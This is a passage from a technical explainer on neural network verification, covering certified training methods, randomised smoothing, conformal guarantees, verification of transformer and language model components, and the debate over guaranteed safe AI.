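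VNN-COMP doesn't require proofs for unsat verdicts. Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal, and only a few verifiers could currently provide them.

### Reading a verification claim

1. Find out which network file, input set and property the query contained, and whether the deployed model uses the same number format.
2. For sat, run the counterexample on the deployed model, after rounding it to an input that the system can receive.
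3. For unsat, find out whether the tool proved the property or only failed to find a violation. An "unsat" from SobolBox, for example, is never a proof.
4. Delete the output condition from the query and run it again. If the answer is still unsat, the input conditions contradict each other and the original verdict is worthless.
5. Compare the proved margin with the possible rounding error. Be especially careful if the network comes from an untrusted source.
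6. If there is a certificate, find out which program checked it, whether it has holes, and whether it covers preprocessing.
7. If there is no certificate, try a second verifier with separate code. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both use the library auto_LiRPA, so a bug there could mislead both.
8. If the claim is a percentage, look for the number of tasks that ran out of time, and count them as unknown.

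## Training a network so that it can be verified

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to label the training examples correctly, but does nothing to keep the bounds on its output tight. Many ReLUs end up unstable, errors in the bounds grow from layer to layer, and a verifier has to split the problem into more cases than it can handle. Training on adversarial examples makes a network harder to attack but usually doesn't make it easier to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, measured this on four image benchmarks, allowing up to 600 seconds to verify each image. The last column covers only the first 500 test images from each benchmark.

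| Images and L∞ radius | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |

In the first row, the attacks fail on nearly three quarters of the images, but the verifier verified only 6 of 500. The TinyImageNet result is better, perhaps because the radius is so small.

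### The worst loss over the perturbation set

So far S has been fixed. A developer who can still change it can aim for robustness directly, using the min–max objective of Mądry and colleagues: choose the weights that minimise the average, over the training examples, of the worst loss in P(x). The worst loss is as hard to compute as the smallest margin, and training needs it for every example, many times over. Developers therefore replace it with something easier. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input an attack can find, which may be too low. Certified training computes a proved lower bound on the margin and uses the loss at that margin, which may be too high:

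loss found by an attack ≤ worst loss ≤ loss at the proved margin

In the two-class network at radius 1, an attack that reaches the smallest margin, 0.5, finds the true worst loss, 0.474. The interval bound of −1.5 on the margin gives a loss of 1.701. But if the attack stalls at (−0.5, 0), it gives a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079, so training does little to improve the network at this example.

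### What interval bounds do to the weights

To see how the two methods change a network, give x₂ an adjustable weight w in the two-class network:

B = ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) + ReLU(x₁ − wx₂)

The original network has w = 1. For every w between 0 and 1, B's highest score on the square is 2, so the smallest margin stays at 0.5 and adversarial training has no reason to change w. The interval bound on the margin does depend on w:

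2.5 − 2(1 + w) = 0.5 − 2w

Certified training therefore lowers w. Once w is below 0.25, the bound is positive, which is enough to prove the property using intervals alone. The bound is exact when w = 0.

This can reduce accuracy. Suppose the training data also contain the input (1, 2) with the correct label B. B scores 3 there and wins when w = 1, but scores 2 and loses to A's 2.5 when w is below 0.25. Keeping the correct label requires w above 0.75, so no value of w meets both requirements. The original network labels (1, 2) correctly, and a better verifier can prove that it is robust on the whole square, so the loss of accuracy comes from the weak bound and not from robustness itself.

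### A schedule of growing radii

Sven Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that training with interval bounds works on image classifiers if the radius grows slowly. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the schedule (IBP stands for interval bound propagation):

1. Optionally, train for a few passes through the data on the ordinary loss.
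2. Increase the radius gradually from 0 to its final value. Originally this took hundreds of passes.
3. During the increase, minimise κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · certified loss, and lower κ from 1 to 0.

At radius 0 the certified loss equals the ordinary loss. In the two-class network with w = 1, the interval bound on the margin is 2.5 − 4r, so it falls only from 2.5 to 2.1 when r increases from 0 to 0.1, and the certified loss is only slightly above the ordinary one. The network can first learn to classify and then adapt as the radius grows and the bounds get looser.

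In 2021 Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule by choosing better initial weights, adding normalisation layers and penalising loose bounds early in training. They also dropped the gradual change in κ, and later work did the same. Kaulen and colleagues found that restoring this change improved the results of interval training.

### Why looser bounds can train better

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with five kinds of bounds and found that tighter bounds mostly produced worse networks. This is surprising because one would expect a tighter bound to improve training by giving a better estimate of the worst loss. The tightness score in the table is higher for methods that prove more images robust on a fixed, ordinarily trained network.

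| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy at radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals at unstable ReLUs, exact formulas elsewhere) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals in the hidden layers, CROWN at the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

This must come from the search for weights, which follows the slope of the loss, and not from the bounds themselves. hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, so it certifies every image that intervals certify. With a perfect search, hBox training would therefore do at least as well as interval training.

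Jovanović and colleagues identify two reasons, one of which is that some bounds jump abruptly as the weights change. Suppose the input z of a ReLU ranges from −1 to u, and a tiny change in a weight moves u from 0.99 to 1.01. CROWN chooses the lower line that gives the smaller area, so it switches from y ≥ 0 to y ≥ z, and the lower bound on the output drops from 0 to −1. The slope of the loss just before the jump does not reflect it. CROWN, hBox and the mixed method all have such jumps, whereas interval bounds change continuously.

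The other reason is sensitivity: with some bounds, the loss curves so strongly as the weights change that the slope at the current weights is a poor guide to the loss even a short step away. Jovanović and colleagues tried to modify the tighter bounds to remove these defects, but fixing one property often made another worse. In practice, developers train with loose bounds and then verify with tight ones.

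### Mixing the two losses

Pure interval training penalises a network for errors that a good verifier would remove. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, therefore combine the two losses in a method called MTL-IBP:

(1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_ver

Here L_adv is the loss found by an attack, L_ver is the loss from interval bounds, and α is a number between 0 and 1. For the two-class network at radius 1, α = 0.5 gives 1.088 and α = 0.01 gives 0.486. The resulting loss may be above or below the true worst loss. It doesn't have to be a valid bound, because the guarantee comes from the verifier that checks the finished network.

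On CIFAR-10, the best compromise between ordinary and certified accuracy came with α between 0.001 and 0.01 for radius 2/255, and around 0.5 for radius 8/255. Branch and bound is less effective at large radii, so the network needs tighter bounds from the start.

α has to be found by trial, because how closely the mixed loss approximates the true worst loss doesn't predict the quality of the network. De Palma and colleagues tested this by estimating the worst loss with 15 seconds of branch and bound per score difference. The best networks came from a mixed loss that was above the estimate at radius 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

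SABR, an earlier method, combines attacks and intervals differently. It runs an attack, draws a small box near the input it finds, and computes interval bounds only for that box. In the two-class network, the box of radius 0.1 around (0.9, 0) contains the worst input, (1, 0). The interval upper bound on B's score in that box is 2.2, so the margin there is at least 0.3. This is much closer to the true 0.5 than −1.5 is, but it doesn't cover the rest of the square.

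Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already gone through adversarial training. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to reproduce the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces L_adv with a measure of how far the new network's softmax values on attacked images are from the teacher's on the originals. If the teacher assigns 0.9 to the correct class and 0.1 to another, training has a finite target for the difference between the two scores, ln 9 or about 2.2. With ordinary labels, a larger difference always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

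### Certified accuracy in 2026

The VNN-COMP benchmark Challenging Certified Training uses networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report results for each network on all 10,000 test images. The table shows the three networks with the standard seven-layer design. The last column counts the undecided images as proved, which gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

| Images and L∞ radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Robust at most |
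|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |

α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks across these and three wider networks. At 1,000 seconds each, the unfinished tasks took almost 35 days of computing time.

The timeouts can make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. The wider CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but its true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%, so it may be more robust and just harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a bottleneck, since a better training method is of limited use if the guarantees take too much computation to establish.

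Longer time limits matter less for comparing training methods. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, the same settings still performed best. For MTL-IBP at radius 2/255, this reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend developing networks that are quick to verify instead of spending more time on the last few images.

The next table compares the benchmark's networks with other methods. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

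| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, benchmark networks | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% | 41.21% / 27.81% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the 2023 method beats both newer ones on both measures. This suggests that careful tuning can matter more than the choice of method. In a controlled search with 300 trials per method, Kaulen and colleagues improved the standard accuracy of an older method, CROWN-IBP, by nearly six percentage points.

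Published figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly use the test images to choose their settings. Kaulen and colleagues also did this to keep their results comparable, but when they repeated their search for CIFAR-10 settings with separate validation images, the results were worse in every case.

At radius 8/255, the certified accuracy of ReLU networks has hardly improved since 2021, when Shi and colleagues reached 34.97% with interval training. AD-CERT is less than one percentage point higher. Standard accuracy has risen more, from 48.94% to between 53% and 57%. SortNet, from 2022, still has the highest certified accuracy in this setting. It doesn't use ReLU layers, and its design guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change in any input, so a large enough margin at the original image proves robustness.

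### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

In De Palma's figures, certified training gives lower standard accuracy than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 88.23% with adversarial training and 81.55% with certified training at radius 2/255, and 78.16% and 55.13% respectively at 8/255. Adversarial training already reduces accuracy compared with ordinary training.

Part of this loss would be unavoidable if images of different classes were so close together that their perturbation sets overlapped. Otherwise, the loss is avoidable in principle. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader and colleagues that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. So if some continuous function correctly labels every image throughout its perturbation set by a clear margin, then some ReLU network does too, and interval bounds can certify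 it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that this network has a practical size or that training can find it. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at radius 8/255, since SortNet does much better there. The theorem rules out such limits when network size is unrestricted, but a seven-layer network could still have them. The gains from tuning show that at least some of the reported loss was avoidable. It is still unknown how much of the rest is due to the bounds, the search for weights or the size of the networks.

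### Repairing a network with its own counterexamples

If a network already works well and violates φ only in a few places, retraining it from scratch may be wasteful. SpecRepair, the tool that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues built, repairs it in a loop:

1. Express φ as a number that is negative wherever the network violates it, and use a general-purpose optimiser to search for such inputs.
2. Continue training on the original data, with a penalty for every counterexample found.
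3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the search finds nothing.
4. Run a verifier. If it finds another counterexample, go back to step 2.

The loss in step 2 is

ordinary loss + the sum of μᵢ · max(0, −mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the margin at the i-th counterexample and μᵢ is the weight of its penalty. A counterexample adds nothing to the loss once the network handles it correctly.

In the two-class network at radius 1.3, the search might find (1.3, 0), where the margin is −0.1. Retraining could fix this point by multiplying the second ReLU's output by 0.9, which lowers B's score there to 2.47. But at the corner (1.3, 1.3), the first ReLU alone still gives B a score of 2.6, so the property remains false and the loop continues. Raising A's score from 2.5 to 2.7 would make the property true across the whole square. It would change the label only where B scores between 2.5 and 2.7, so the effect on accuracy could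 be small.

The slow verifier typically runs only once, at the end. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that SpecRepair repaired more networks than comparable tools while preserving their accuracy, in tests on ACAS Xu and two image benchmarks. The tool can fail to repair a network, and it stops trying after a fixed number of rounds.

Repair seems best suited to systems like ACAS Xu, with small networks and a short list of properties. For robustness around thousands of images, penalising counterexamples is much like adversarial training, which does little to tighten the verifier's bounds. Repair could remove every violation and still leave a network that no verifier can prove correct in a reasonable time.

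Francobaldi and colleagues avoid this problem in SMiLE by building simple limits into the network. A large network h computes an intermediate value, and two much simpler functions of the same input set lower and upper limits for it. The model moves any value outside these limits to the nearer limit. A solver can then leave h out and check whether the property holds for every value within the limits.

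For example, let the limits for a single input x be x − 0.1 and x + 0.1, and the output be the limited value. If two inputs differ by at most 0.1, their outputs can't differ by more than 0.3, whatever h computes. Training alternates between finding pairs of inputs that could violate the property and adjusting the weights, until the solver proves that no such pair is left. The proof then covers the whole input space, which makes the method suitable for global robustness, monotonicity and fairness. But the limits can be stricter than necessary, because they have to rule out values that h would never have produced.

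## Weaker guarantees for networks too large to verify exactly

The vision transformers at VNN-COMP 2026 have only about 70,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled 123 of their 200 tasks. Today's language models are also transformers, and many have billions of parameters. Nobody can verify models that large exactly, so researchers establish weaker guarantees about them.

### What makes transformers hard to bound

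A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Attention layers let the tokens exchange information. For one token, attention works as follows:

1. Multiply the token's numbers by a fixed matrix to get a query q. In the same way, compute a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for every token j.
2. Compute a score for each token j, aⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the query.
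3. Apply softmax to the scores. This gives positive weights sⱼ that add up to 1.
4. Output the weighted average s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

Steps 2 and 4 multiply two numbers that both depend on the attacker's input, whereas a ReLU network only multiplies by fixed weights. Suppose a query is 1 + e and a key is 1 − e, with e between −0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 1 − e², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval bounds treat the two factors as independent and give 0.25 to 2.25, a range eight times as wide. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stores the product as a polynomial in e, which keeps it exact. But the number of terms grows with every multiplication, so in deep networks the method has to replace the smaller terms with a cruder bound.

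Softmax causes a similar loss if a verifier bounds each weight separately. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three weights in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. From the ranges alone, the second weight could equal the first. But softmax weights must add up to 1, and the lowest values already do, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest.

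Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve one part of the problem exactly. They find the highest possible weighted average when each token's value vⱼ is fixed and each score has its own range. Raising a score pulls the average towards that token's value, so the average is highest when every token with a value above some cutoff has its highest score and every other token has its lowest. A verifier can therefore sort the values and try each possible cutoff. With 100 tokens, this means checking about 100 candidates instead of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

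Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, subtracts the mean from a token's list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Both depend on the input, and if the standard deviation might be close to zero, a simple bound on the quotient becomes enormous. Zhang and colleagues cap this bound using the fact that no normalised entry can exceed √(d − 1) in size, where d is now the length of the token's list. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with d = 768, the cap is about 27.7.

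Bounds for the products are still improving. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, use adjustable linear bounds, much as α-CROWN adjusts the lower line of a ReLU. They verified many cases that earlier methods could not, and their bounds were tighter by a margin that grew with the network's depth. Memory is a separate obstacle, because standard bound-propagation programs keep all their matrices on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split the matrices across several processors, using techniques from the training of large models. This allows larger networks to be handled but doesn't by itself tighten the bounds.

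The VNN-COMP vision transformers show the limits of verification when the guarantee is not weakened. One has two layers and the other three, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that the designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because its constants are then fixed. Even with this simplification, more than a third of the tasks, which the designers had chosen to be difficult, remained unresolved at a radius of only 1/255. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, more than 1,600 times as many as either network.

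### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids bounding the network's internal values. It only needs to run the network, so it works for any architecture. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved the standard form of the guarantee in 2019. Given a network f, they define a new classifier:

g(x) = the label that f gives most often to x + noise

The noise is a random number added to each input, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the label A to a noisy copy of x with probability p, where p is more than ½. Then g gives the label A to every x* whose L2 distance from x is less than

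R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.64 when σ = 0.5.

The formula comes from how fast the share of noisy copies labelled A can fall from p as the attacker moves x. For a given p, no network boundary makes the share fall faster than a flat one at right angles to the attacker's move. Such a boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. Once the attacker has moved that far, x* is on the boundary and only half of the copies get the label A.

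Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. For the two-class network at (0, 0) with σ = 0.5, about 99.4% of noisy copies get the label A. If 994 out of 1,000 samples do, a standard statistical bound gives p ≥ 0.982, with a failure probability of 0.001. The resulting certified radius is 1.05, most of the true distance of 1.25 to the nearest tie.

The failure probability is the chance that the random noise samples are so unrepresentative that the bound on p is too high. This happens in at most one run in 1,000, and the certificate may then be false. Someone who certifies 10,000 images this way should expect up to ten such failures. More samples allow larger radii, but with diminishing returns. The table shows this for the best case, in which every noisy copy gets the same label.

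| Samples | Lower bound on p | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

The certificate applies only to g, whose output can differ from f's. At (1.2, 1.2), B scores 2.4, so the two-class network outputs A. But this point is near a corner of the region where the network outputs A, and only about 42% of its noisy copies land inside that region, so the smoothed classifier outputs B. An engineer who certifies g but deploys f has no guarantee. Deploying g means running the network on many noisy copies for every prediction, with a further small chance that the samples give the wrong output for g.

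Smoothing scales to large transformers but requires retraining the classifier on noisy inputs, according to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of classifiers that screen language models for harmful content. The guarantee also shrinks when converted to the L∞ norm. In an image with 3,072 values, an L2 ball of radius 1.05 contains an L∞ ball of radius 0.019, or almost five brightness levels. In an image with 150,528 values, the same L2 radius gives an L∞ radius of less than one level.

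Text needs a different kind of noise, such as hiding each word of a sentence at random with probability, say, 0.9. If an attacker replaces one word, the new word appears in only 10% of noisy copies, so p can fall by at most 0.1. Any label with p above 0.6 is then safe against every one-word replacement. But the network has to classify sentences from about a tenth of their words. *CertMoE* (2026) applies smoothing to mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token through only some of their parts.

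### Conformal guarantees

The verifiers NNV and n2v include a statistical method based on conformal prediction. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV's version scales better to large networks and inputs than its other methods, but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Applied to the margin, the basic form of conformal prediction works like this:

1. Choose a probability distribution over P(x), such as one that makes every point equally likely.
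2. Draw n inputs from it, run the network on each, and record the lowest margin.
3. Conclude that the next input drawn from the same distribution will have at least this margin, with probability n/(n + 1) or more.

This conclusion requires no knowledge of the network because all n + 1 inputs come from the same distribution, so the last one has at most a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the lowest.

In the two-class network at radius 1.3, the property is false, but B wins or ties on only about 2% of the square. There is a one-in-seven chance that 99 samples all miss this region. The method would then report that a random input has a 99% chance of a positive margin. The 99% is an average over all possible sets of samples, so a single unlucky set can make the network look safer than it is. A stricter version accounts for this by stating a confidence level. If 299 random inputs all have a positive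 margin, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of inputs fail.

Neither version rules out a counterexample, which is the main difference from randomised smoothing. In randomised smoothing, the defender draws the noise and the attacker may choose any x* within the radius, whereas a conformal guarantee assumes that the inputs themselves are random. That assumption can be reasonable for sensor errors if the chosen distribution resembles the real errors, but an attacker will look for inputs in the 2% that the guarantee does not cover.

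### Proofs about parts of language models

A language model takes text as input, and text has no obvious equivalent of a small L∞ ball. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token additions to a prompt. Most verifiers therefore perturb the embeddings, as in the safeNLP benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues used such sets to check a published claim about the smallest version of GPT-2. Earlier researchers had identified two of its attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel) as detectors of repeated words. For each of 60 sentences with a repeated name, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that the token to which each head pays most attention stays the same as long as no embedding value changes by more than ε. At ε = 0.0005, they proved this in all 60 sentences for one head but in only one sentence for the other.

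These proofs concern the model's first layer, where the bounds need no sampling. But the sets are tiny. Their radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is, by the paper's estimate, only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. The set around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence, so the proof adds no guarantee against an attacker who can only type text.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the whole model, testing whether the most likely next token in the full vocabulary stays the same. They approximated the layers by a linear formula and added an allowance for the error. The proved limit on this error was at least 75 times as large as an estimate from random samples on a small test model. For GPT-2, they used the sampled estimate with a safety factor of two; a smaller factor produced two false certificates. They describe all their certified results as sound, but a sampled estimate can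 miss the worst error, so the whole-model result is strong evidence, not a proof. An attack found no counterexample in 450 tests, 150 of them on GPT-2.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify the tools that researchers use to interpret language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that reconstructs a layer's internal values from a small number of active features, to which people attach labels such as "pathogen". The labels are useful only if the reconstruction is accurate. Let H be the internal values at a layer. The property is

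for every H in a given set, no entry of H − SAE(H) is larger than δ in size

where SAE(H) is the reconstruction. A verifier can check this like any other property of a merged network, and a binary search finds the smallest δ it can prove. For GPT-2, δ was below 1 at an early layer but rose in later layers. Attacks found larger errors there too, so loose bounds don't explain the whole increase. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds cut the proved δ by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the top 20 for all inputs in the set.

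Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers can't yet handle the full model. They built the set for each layer from sampled internal values instead of carrying the attacker's input set through all the earlier layers. To close this gap, they plan to choose a box of values for each block of the model and prove that the block maps everything in its box into the next one. If every proof succeeds, they combine into a proof about the whole model. For the sixth layer, the sets they could verify were about five times too small.

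Other proofs use knowledge of how a model works. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to return the largest of several numbers. Running such a model on every possible input also proves its accuracy, but that proof is long. Knowing the mechanism allows shorter proofs, because one argument can cover many inputs. An incomplete understanding of the mechanism gives a weaker bound.

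*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) tries this at the scale of GPT-2, for the task of closing a quotation. The property compares a few candidate tokens on a declared set of prompts, and a solver checks it using exact fractions. The solver verifies a specially constructed version of the model, not GPT-2's original mechanism. The paper records a counterexample outside the declared prompts, so the result can't be extended to quotations in general.

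### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

Language models usually sample each token from the probabilities they compute, so one prompt can produce many different answers. A natural specification is that the probability of a harmful answer stays below some limit.

For a single prompt, a program can bound the probability of a harmful answer by exploring the tree of possible answers. Suppose the answers explored so far have a total probability of 0.92, of which harmful ones account for 0.02. The unexplored answers have the remaining 0.08, so the probability of harm lies between 0.02 and 0.10. Exploring further narrows the range. The bound is certain, apart from rounding error, but there are so many possible long answers that the unexplored share may stay large.

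Sampling is simpler. If 3,000 randomly sampled answers to a prompt are all harmless, the probability of a harmful answer is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A service that receives the same prompt a million times could still give up to a thousand harmful answers. Both methods cover only the prompt tested and need a way to decide which answers are harmful.

### Can verification cover general-purpose models?

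In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Seshia, Szegedy and Wing, proposed guaranteed safe AI. It combines a model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. These three parts correspond closely to E, φ and the proof that S satisfies φ.

Supporters of this kind of approach argue that narrow properties are enough to prevent many serious accidents, without claiming that anyone can define good behaviour in general. They also argue that the proof can concern ordinary software around the model. Suppose an AI agent can ask a bank to transfer money, and a small program blocks any request above $100. To prove that no larger transfer goes through, the verifier treats the program as S and the AI model as part of E, and assumes that the model may output anything, so the model's size doesn't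 matter. Claude has written machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries, which suggests that such proofs are also becoming much easier to produce.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes similar checks placed before and after a language model. Exact rules can compare the dates, identifiers and amounts in an answer with a trusted record. The designers of safeNLP suggest that small verified classifiers could screen text before a larger system receives it.

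Critics reply that nobody can write down the most important properties. *Beyond Red-Teaming* acknowledges that "harmful behaviour" has no natural specification, as Bollig found for pictures of dogs. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* concedes that formal methods can't express enough about free text, and leaves judgements of meaning to neural networks, without guarantees.

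Another objection comes from Andrew Dickson, who argued in a 2024 essay that proofs apply to symbols and models, and that nobody has models of biology or human society accurate enough to prove what an AI system will do to them. For example, a verifier can't prove that a piece of medical advice won't injure someone without enough knowledge of the patient, or that a message won't start a panic without enough knowledge of its readers.

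In the bank example, the $100 rule holds whatever the model does, but the model could still make a hundred transfers of $99. A limit on the daily total would fix this, and a verifier could prove that the limit holds. No such rule can distinguish a permitted $50 transfer to a fraudster from a legitimate one. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many serious harms have to pass through a point where software can check a precise condition. Harms involving payments, commands to machines or access to files often do. Persuasion and bad advice reach people as ordinary text, and the critics have the stronger case there.
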